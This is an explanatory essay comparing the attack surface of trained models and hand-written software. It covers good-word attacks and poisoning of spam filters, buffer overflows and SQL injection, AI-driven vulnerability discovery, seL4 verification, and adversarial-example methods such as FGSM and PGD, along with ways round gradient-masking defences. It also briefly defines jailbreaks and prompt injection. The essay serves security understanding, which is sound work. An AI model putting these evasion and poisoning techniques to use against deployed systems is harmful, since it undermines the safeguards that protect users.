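# Are trained AI systems easier or harder to attack than hand-written software?

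## What would it mean for a trained system to be easier to attack than written code?

Most software is hand-written, or conventional. Programmers decide on each rule and write it in a programming language, and the computer carries it out. To build a trained system, such as a neural network, engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A procedure then changes the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward. Nobody writes the resulting rules. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing security tools analyse human-written instructions, which a trained model does not have. The model's behaviour is emergent, meaning that it arises from training or from the interaction of simple parts, without a designer specifying it.

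Attackers can make both trained systems and hand-written software fail. Which is easier to attack depends a good deal on what "easier" means. Spam filters are a convenient example because people have built both kinds.

### Two spam filters

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam-filtering rules by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that a single test for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, gives each rule a score. It adds up the scores of the rules that match a message and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default (Apache SpamAssassin, *Adjusting Rule Scores*).

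Graham then trained a filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. It counted how often each word occurred in each group and used the counts to calculate, for every word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For each new message, it took the fifteen words whose probabilities were farthest from a neutral 0.5, combined those probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for weighing evidence), and treated the message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. It also found signs of spam he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which turned out to be as good an indicator as any pornographic term.

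Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a conference paper of 2005, write the usual trained filter of this family, naive Bayes, as a sum:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legit | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

Each term after the first is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. So both filters add up numbers and compare the total with a threshold. They differ in where the numbers come from, but real filters can mix the two sources. People wrote SpamAssassin's rules, but a genetic algorithm set the points in version 2 and a simple neural network set them in version 3, as Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains. A clean comparison needs a hand-written filter whose rules and points all come from people.

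### Attack, accident and what the attacker knows

Spammers have two basic ways to try to evade a filter that looks at words, which *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes as disguising bad words ("che4p" for "cheap") and inserting good ones, meaning words typical of legitimate mail. Disguise works on a simple rule that looks for an exact word, but less well on a filter that keeps learning, because the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original. Inserting good words has no effect on a filter that counts only bad signs, but in a trained filter each good word lowers the spam score. Spammers learned this early. *"In vivo" spam filtering* records them putting stray punctuation and HTML comments inside words to get past simple filters, and adding common English words to messages because they knew about Bayesian filters.

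Trained systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. Graham prints a spam that reached him by chance because it was full of words like "perl" and "python", which are common in a programmer's ordinary mail. An attacker searches for such failures, and the search makes a large difference. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam to both of the filters they tested, probably because so many spams already contained random words, but that adding carefully chosen words got half of all blocked spam through.

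A spam filter's accuracy on everyday mail measures how often it fails by accident, and can mislead about its adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs, or changes to the system, to make it fail. The second filter in the study, a maximum entropy model, has the same form as naive Bayes but fits its weights to a different criterion. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 31% fewer ordinary spams than naive Bayes. But it also relied on some very large negative weights, so a spammer who found the right words needed fewer of them to get past it.

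A claim about robustness means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's internals completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Graham considered this kind of attack on his own spam filter when he asked how far spammers would get if they "knew exactly what you were doing". He answered that they would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's own. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, thought the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who know less.

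In the good-word study they gave the spammer either nothing but public text collections or the right to send test messages. The spammer with test messages starts from one legitimate message and one spam and changes single words until he has two messages that differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Any dictionary word that tips the barely-spam message over is a good word. A longer version of the search also ranks the words by weight. The figures are for getting half of the blocked spam past each filter:

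| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words added (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Longer search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The naive Bayes filter is slightly weaker than the rule filter when the attacker has no access to either, but clearly stronger when the attacker has access. Access also differs between rule filters and trained ones, for reasons that have little to do with training. The SpamAssassin project publishes its rules and their scores, which gives any spammer white-box knowledge, while the word counts in Graham's filter are kept in one person's mailbox, where a spammer can't easily see them.

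### A bug and a miss are different units

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. In written code, the flaw is normally a departure from the specification, which states what the program must do. Suppose a spam filter's attachment reader writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can use this to take over the mail server by sending a crafted message. No specification allows that, and a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. For some programs, engineers have even proved mathematically that the code meets its specification, which is called formal verification.

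Either filter can miss a spam without a faulty line of code. The rule filter added its points correctly, got 4.8, and let the message in. The trained filter's arithmetic was correct too. Both missed the message because they don't fully match people's idea of spam, which nobody has written down in full, and perhaps nobody could. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* points out that a message is spam because it was blindly mass-mailed, not because of its content, but a content filter checks only the content. The labelled examples used for training serve as an incomplete specification. Lowd and Meek accepted a false alarm rate of 10% partly because the Hotmail users who labelled their 500,000 training messages made mistakes or disagreed about what spam is. Graham wanted each user to decide what counts as spam.

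So the specification is missing because of the job more than the method, since the rule filter lacks one too. But people use training mostly for jobs they cannot specify, so trained systems have this problem far more often. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself. They add that proofs about traditional software assume a fixed and known machine, whereas AI systems often work in surroundings that the designer only partly knows. They also say that the statistical guarantees available for learned behaviour need prohibitively many examples, even under somewhat unrealistic assumptions.

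A count of bugs in written code can't be compared directly with an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or target tasks on which an attack works. Programmers list bugs and fix them one by one. But an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong, is usually one of a great many similar inputs that would also work, so researchers report a success rate for trained models instead of a count.

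### Six yardsticks

The two systems can be compared by asking whether a failing input exists, how much effort it takes to find, how reliably it works, whether it also works on other systems, how much harm it causes, and whether anyone can repair the weakness. Lowd and Meek attacked only trained filters, so the comparison with a rule filter is based on how such a filter works rather than on a matched experiment.

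The existence of a successful attack doesn't show which filter is easier to attack, because both let some spam through. Graham expected future spam to be just a friendly line and a link, and a message like that could get past either filter.

The rule filter looks weaker when judged by the effort an attack takes. A spammer can run a copy of an open-source filter on his own computer and edit a message, unobserved, until its total falls below the threshold. If he cannot copy a trained filter, he must send it test mail, and whether that is worthwhile depends on his business. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for reaching 10 million inboxes, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The effort required also changes with the tools available. Josten and Weis (2024) re-examined SpamAssassin's trained component in *Investigating the Effectiveness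 of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* because cheap language models can reword spam.

The reliability of an attack varies a lot among trained filters. In one test, Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam, chosen at random from a list that the quick search had found. The amount of spam blocked fell by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maximum entropy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that adding a single good word to each message raised the share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed from 19% to 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over 100 repetitions. A spammer could not have known beforehand how well this would work, but he can know that for an attack on published rules, at least as far as the score depends on the text alone.

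An attack transfers when it is built against one system and also works on another. Identical copies of a rule filter have identical gaps, so a message that gets past one gets past them all. Trained filters differ more from one another. A word list drawn from Reuters news needed 112 words to get past naive Bayes and 735 to get past maximum entropy, while a list from USENET discussions needed 257 and 149, respectively. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, gets a message past Graham's personal filter but hardly anyone else's. That protection comes from training a separate filter for each person, so a provider that trains one filter for all its users loses most of it.

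Judged by the harm an attack can do, however, the trained filter is worse. A missed spam wastes a second of the reader's time whichever filter missed it, and either program could have an exploitable bug in the code that reads messages. But the trained filter can also be attacked through its training data, because it learns from the mail it receives. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack on the filter SpamBayes in which the attacker's messages, once in the training data, raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary. Corrupting training data like this is called poisoning. The victim loses good mail, which Graham thought an order of magnitude worse for most users than receiving spam.

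A programmer can fix one trick with one new rule, but Graham's six months suggest that this gets harder as the tricks add up. Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on 5,000 more messages in which they had altered the spam, and gave these extra weight. Both filters then blocked the altered spam to within 1.4% of how well they had blocked ordinary spam before. Retraining works only if the filter's owner does it faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)". Changing the filter's design can do more against this one attack. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes a model in which no added word can lower the spam score, so the spammer has to write substantially new spam.

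### The model inside the program

Graham's trained filter is mostly written code. He wrote the part that splits a message into words, chose to look at fifteen of them, and gave any word the filter had never seen a spam probability of 0.4. A spammer who breaks up a word with an HTML comment is attacking the splitting code, whether training or a person set the filter's weights.

Deployed AI products also combine trained models with ordinary code. Böhme and colleagues expect more and more systems to have one component that returns approximate, probabilistic results while the rest is deterministic code. In a chat assistant, the language model works alongside login pages, databases and programs that act on its output, and an attacker can look for a bug in any of these. He can also try a jailbreak, in which a user's input gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injection,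 which hides instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them against its user's wishes. Knowing that someone has broken into "an AI system" is therefore not enough to tell which part failed.

### The question in 2015

In *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, considered the broader question of whether long-term progress in AI would make security easier or harder overall, and judged the answer "unclear". It expected systems to become more complex in construction and behaviour, and thought that AI-based attacks might be extremely effective. But defenders would also have AI and machine learning, which, together with more reliable low-level software, might make hardened systems much less vulnerable than those of 2015. Russell and colleagues included the same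 paragraph in their article.

These reasons concern AI as a tool for attackers and defenders at least as much as AI as a target. Only the point about complexity bears directly on whether a trained component is easier to attack than a written one. The survey's contributors added, without giving an argument, that the conflict appears to favour defenders from a cryptographic perspective. Presumably they meant that a slightly longer key adds almost no work for its owner but multiplies the work of anyone trying to guess it. That advantage depends on a secret that the attacker cannot learn piece by piece, and Lowd and Meek's spammer was learning it piece by piece with a few thousand test messages.

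## How easily is hand-written software broken?

The faulty attachment reader imagined earlier has a memory-safety error, one of the oldest and most damaging kinds of flaw in hand-written software. Another old flaw, SQL injection, makes a database run part of a visitor's text as a command. Both flaws are still common, even though engineers know how to rule them out.

### From input to control

A program written in C or C++ keeps its data in a long row of numbered memory cells. Suppose one routine in the attachment reader copies the file's name into memory, one character after another. When the routine starts, the computer sets aside 64 cells for the name. Close by, it stores the return address, the place in the code where it should continue once the routine ends. C doesn't check that the name fits, so the programmer has to. If he forgets, a 100-character name fills the 64 cells and runs into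 the cells beyond, overwriting the return address. When the routine ends, the computer jumps to whatever address is now stored there. If the characters are random, the program crashes. But an attacker who has worked out which characters land on the return address can choose where the computer goes next and so take control of the program.

Modern systems make this harder. A compiler can put a secret value, called a stack canary, in front of the return address, and the program stops if the value has changed. Operating systems also load programs at random addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where to jump. Böhme and colleagues point out that such protections usually make an attack harder rather than impossible. Attackers get round them by combining several flaws. In ordinary code in memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust, a name that is too long causes an error or a clean stop instead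 of overwriting the memory next to it.

Programs give commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by name. A careless programmer builds the command by joining three pieces of text: the start of the command with an opening quotation mark, whatever the customer typed, and a closing quotation mark. The database receives these as one piece of text, in which only the quotation marks separate the name from the command. If the customer types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database reads the rest of what he typed as part of the command. He can then add a condition that is true of every order and see every customer's orders.

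The cure is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and the database works out the structure of the command before it has seen any name. The program passes the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names it has stored. A quotation mark in the name is now just another character. No name, whatever it contains, can change what the command does, so the programmer doesn't have to think of every trick in advance. (Language models receive instructions and reading matter as one stream of text, without such a placeholder, which is what makes prompt injection possible.)

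This protects only the queries where programmers use it. A placeholder can stand for a value but usually not for the name of a table or column, so a programmer who lets visitors choose how to sort a list may go back to joining text. Other programmers never learned the method or maintain old code. SQL injection rose from third place in 2024 to second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking by MITRE, an American non-profit that tracks types of software flaw.

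### What the yearly counts measure

Researchers and companies register the flaws they disclose in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from this catalogue, add up to 14,287 entries for 2020, 39,718 for 2024, 47,801 for 2025 and 100,928 for 2026 up to 21 November. Other trackers' counts differ slightly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted its 100,000th entry of the year on 13 November, while another tracker stood at 97,664 the next morning.

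The share of memory-safety errors depends mostly on the programming language. Across the whole catalogue, website flaws are the most common. The Stack counted more than 8,000 cases of cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a stranger's text as code, among the entries for 2025. Writing past the end of memory ranked fifth on MITRE's list, but attackers are known to have used 12 flaws of this type, the most of any in the top five, compared with 4 for SQL injection. In large C and C++ programs, memory errors dominate. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) uses 70% of all vulnerabilities as the industry's usual figure for memory errors.

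Google (2024) reports that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, as its programmers moved to memory-safe languages for new code. In 2025 the share dropped below 20%. The share could also fall because other flaws became more common, so Vander Stoep's figures for flaws per line of code are better evidence. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, with one known memory-safety flaw, which its engineers caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code over the years.

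The ratio is uncertain because it rests on one flaw and people have searched the C code for much longer. But even if the Rust code held a hundred times as many flaws as anyone has found, its flaw density would still be fifty times lower than the C code's. Rust doesn't remove the problem entirely, because code that deals directly with hardware has to switch off some of Rust's checks. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such "unsafe" blocks, and the one flaw led Android to introduce new training on writing them.

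Android's density figures, like every count of disclosed flaws, depend on how hard people looked. A program that nobody examines has no recorded flaws. Epoch AI notes that Linux had a very large number in 2024 and 2025, partly because the project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes.

The early months of 2026 show how much cataloguing alone can change the total. From January to April, the catalogue gained about 4,300 more entries than in the same months of 2025. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) breaks the figures down by issuer. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, went from 785 entries to 4,313, partly because it gave CVE numbers to flaws it had already published under its own numbering. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other issuer has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together, these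 two increases are as large as the whole rise, since changes among the other issuers roughly cancelled out.

That explanation soon stopped being sufficient. Gamblin projected 5,784 entries for October, assuming conditions stayed as they had been up to April, but the actual number was 17,004. The share of entries rated high or critical in severity also rose, from 41% in October 2025 to 50% a year later, when there were four times as many entries. Companies were also fixing far more flaws in their own products. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports 3,686 security fixes in the desktop version of Google's Chrome browser from January to October 2026, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Most of these flaws must have existed already and become much easier to find, since Google's programmers can hardly have started making fourteen times as many mistakes.

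Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen cites, attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. This is hard to check because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), a report on research by Google's threat analysts, adds that cloud companies often fix such flaws without asking for a CVE number. By 9 November, only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, were credited to Anthropic, the AI company with the best-known search programme.

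Most disclosed flaws cause no known harm. Google's analysts observed attackers exploiting 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, although the number of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in those eight months. Because so few are known to be exploited, the number of disclosed flaws is a poor guide to how often attackers break into hand-written software. It is more useful as a lower limit on how many ways there were to break in.

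### What AI found in old code

At first, AI systems found small numbers of previously unknown flaws in well-maintained programs. In August 2025, Google reported the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, an agent built by its DeepMind laboratory and Project Zero security team. Most were in widely used open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg. Google said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself and that a human expert checked each report before it was sent.

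In the same month DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to search real open-source programs, without human help, for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems had to supply an input that triggered each flaw, which made scoring fairly objective. The average task cost about $152. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, which are better evidence about the security of the software than the planted ones.

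Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a language model announced in April 2026, raised the numbers by orders of magnitude. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each read one file, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. Another copy checked the reports and threw out trivial ones.

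The oldest flaw they describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of it have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, but the numbers that mark positions in the data wrap round to zero when they get too large, and a start far enough outside the normal range satisfied two conditions that should never both be true. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list and tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the machine. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD computer could crash it remotely.

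A flaw in FFmpeg came from a similar oversight. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Normal video has a handful of slices per frame. In a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an area outside the picture as part of that slice and writes to memory it shouldn't touch. The mistake dates from 2003 and became exploitable in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Testers had long been feeding FFmpeg millions of random video files, a method called fuzzing. Fuzzing has worked very well elsewhere. Google's free fuzzing service has found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in about a thousand projects, according to Böhme and colleagues. But a random file will almost never contain 65,536 slices in one frame, whereas someone reading the code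 can notice that 65,535 has two meanings.

The search was cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Most of the findings that have been checked were real. Memory errors can be confirmed with little doubt, because a checking tool can watch the program run and report any access outside the permitted memory. An earlier Anthropic model had sent 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were genuine. For the wider search of open-source projects, Anthropic hired outside security firms to review the findings. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, reports that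 reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had claimed. By 2 November the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the findings it thinks most severe to reviewers first.

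Outsiders have been less impressed. The security writer Bruce Schneier suspected "something fishy" in the data, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for VulnCheck, Garrity examined the company's public ledger. Among findings with both ratings, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainer's review reduced five reported vulnerabilities to one. Garrity also doubted the rate of valid findings, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since a duplicate can be a real flaw, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) concedes that many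 reported findings were duplicates of others.

Even heavily discounted, the count leaves thousands of confirmed flaws in code that people had searched for years. Age and careful maintenance were therefore weaker evidence than one would like that few flaws were left. A low count from any one searcher is similarly limited evidence. Gamblin records that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and that a newer model then found 271 for Firefox 150.

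Nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. One way to estimate the number would be to see how often independent searchers find the same flaw, since frequent overlap means that there are few flaws within their reach. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, as having "seen a number of cases" of such overlap, and they will release fixes more often as a result. But we can't calculate a rate from that statement, and a better AI model may find flaws that no current searcher can.

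Finding a flaw is also only part of breaking a program. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it. In a broader test, they ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took full control of ten fully patched targets. That is about one full takeover per 700 attempts, and the model had the source code and was attacking test versions of the programs.

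An attacker who starts from a known flaw is much more likely to succeed. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These exploits worked against the engine alone, outside the full browser. The scarcity of people who could do this work once helped protect hand-written software, and that protection is going away.

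### Code with a proof

Searching a program for flaws cannot show that none are left. A formal proof can, within limits, if the program is small. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the smallest workable core of an operating system. It manages the computer's memory and controls which resources each program can use. The first proven version had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the hand-written instructions closest to the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a proof that the C code behaves as specified for every possible input.

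They started with an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, but not how. They then wrote a more detailed version with the data structures and algorithms, and finally the C code. At each step they proved that the lower level can do only what the level above allows, and a program called a proof assistant checked every line of the proof. Because the specification contains no operation in which the kernel crashes or overwrites its own control data, the C code can't do so either. A mistake like OpenBSD's would have blocked the proof, however unlikely the input that triggers it. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, a program running on seL4 cannot read or change data that it has no right to. For some processors, researchers also extended the proof from the C code to the compiled machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

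The proof holds only if the assembly code and boot code are correct and the hardware behaves as its description says, so an attacker can target those assumptions. It also doesn't cover what an attacker can learn by timing operations. This is a practical gap, because the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, read protected data through timing effects in ordinary processors. The specification could also allow something that its writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Finally, the proof covers only the kernel. A web server with an SQL injection flaw still has that flaw when it runs on seL4, although an attacker who takes over the server stays confined to its compartment.

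DARPA tested how much protection such a compartment gives in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. At the start, a red team of professional attackers working for the programme took over a small quadcopter drone without much trouble. Engineers then rebuilt the drone's software with proven components and code generated by tools that rule out memory errors. They later did the same for parts of the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They put the helicopter's mission software on seL4 and left some of it, including an ordinary Linux system for the camera, unproven in separate compartments.

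The red team had six weeks and more knowledge of the system than a real attacker could expect. In the helicopter trials, the organisers also gave them full control of the camera's Linux system, which would have been ruinous in most systems. They could crash Linux, but they couldn't get out of its compartment or disturb the flight. One team's failure in six weeks is weak evidence by itself, but it counts for more here because the kernel had already been proved to prevent such an escape. Jamming the radio link or deceiving the sensors would have been a different kind of attack.

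Little software is formally verified because the proofs take so much work. The seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, roughly 11 for the kernel's own proof and the rest for reusable tools and methods. Writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Böhme and colleagues add that verified systems often lack features or speed that ordinary ones have, that the specification is often longer than the code, and that changes take a lot of work because part of the proof may have to be redone. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying the 5 million lines of Rust in Android would take more than 6,000 person-years, even if proofs got no harder as programs grew.

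## How easily is a trained model made to fail?

A neural network that recognises pictures, like a spam filter, can fail even when its code has no bugs. The pictures that make it fail are usually easy to find, and they differ only slightly from pictures it gets right.

### The first adversarial examples

In the early 2000s, spammers altered their messages to get past trained filters, mostly by trial and error. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, described a general method. The attacker calculates which small changes to an input move the classifier's score fastest in the desired direction, makes them, and repeats. In one test, a support vector machine (an older kind of trained classifier) read an altered handwritten 3 as a 7, although people could plainly see a 3, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October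 2020)* (2020). The method worked well against neural networks only if the attacker also kept the altered input similar to real examples of the class being imitated.

Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image-recognition networks have the same weakness. They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a particular wrong label. They found such a change for every picture and every network they tried. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see.

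They also compared these changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits almost unreadable, but the networks still labelled 51% of them correctly. Testing only with random noise would have suggested that these networks were very robust.

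### Following the slope

Training depends on a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and the procedure uses them to move the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels instead of the weights, and move them so that the loss rises. If x is the original picture, y its correct label and L the loss, he wants to

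maximise L(x′, y) over all pictures x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

The bound ε is the most that any pixel may change. Researchers choose it small enough that people still see the same thing in the picture.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a solution that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" reduces each of its values to its direction, +1 or −1. Every pixel moves up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On small colour photographs, a change of 0.1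 caused an error rate of 87%.

A single step can miss, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the point where the attacker calculated it. *Projected gradient descent*, the method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)))

The attack starts from a random point within the bound. After each step, Proj moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Researchers typically run the attack for a hundred to several thousand steps.

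Ordinary code seldom gives an attacker as much guidance as a neural network does. In FFmpeg, a video with 60,000 slices per frame played no worse than a video with six, so a tester couldn't see from the output that he was getting closer to the flaw. A neural network's loss rises gradually as the attacker approaches a wrong answer, and he can use the network's own training method to work out which changes to the input will raise it further.

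### A thousand small shifts

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs as the trained spam filters did. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average absolute size of 0.1. The attacker shifts each input by 0.01, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Every shift then raises the score:

change in score = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

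No single input has changed by more than 0.01, but an input that was 0.9 below the threshold is now above it.

If the attacker picks the directions at random, about half of the shifts raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If every weight is exactly 0.1 in size, the typical change is √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.03. Fewer than one random attempt in a thousand would raise the score by even 0.1. Raising it by 1.0 would require all thousand directions to be right by chance.

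The gap widens as the number of inputs grows, because the deliberate change is proportional to that number and the random change only to its square root. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the deliberate change would be nearly 400 times as large as the random one. This is also why training a network on noisy inputs protects it poorly against attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random shifts of 0.25 added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the deliberately altered digits.

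A person could also write down a thousand weights, and their sum would be just as fragile. But hand-written rules usually look for something definite, such as a phrase, which a spam message either contains or doesn't. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks are less linear than this example, especially in the direction of the attack, so the sum can explain only part of their fragility.

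### Stickers on a stop sign

These attacks alter digital images, and it was not obvious that they would work on real objects, which appear to a camera at different angles and in different light. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Using full knowledge of a network trained to recognise American road signs, they calculated a pattern of black and white stickers that would work across many views of a stop sign. When the stickers were on a real stop sign, the network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph from the stationary test and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car.

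Anyone could see the stickers, although they looked more like vandalism than an attack. The network also only classified signs and had none of the maps, other sensors or repeated checks that a self-driving car might use.

Attackers who cannot see the weights can estimate the slope by sending slightly different inputs, if the system reports its scores. They can also build the attack on their own model and hope it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits until one small network got all of them wrong. A second network, not used in the attack, got 20.3% of the altered digits wrong, though stronger random noise caused it no errors.

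### Why early defences seemed to work

Researchers proposed many defences, and most looked good in their inventors' own tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained that the standard attack follows the gradient to find pictures that the network gets wrong. A defence that spoils the gradient stops this attack, but the network still gets those pictures wrong.

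Some of the defences spoiled the gradient by cleaning each picture with an operation that has no usable gradient of its own, such as rounding. Since the cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the defence normally but skip the cleaning step when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Other defences changed each picture at random, so the gradient was different every time. The attacker can average the gradient over many random changes, much as the makers of the stop-sign stickers worked with many views. A few defences ran the picture through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. For these, the attacker can restate the problem in variables that avoid the long calculation.

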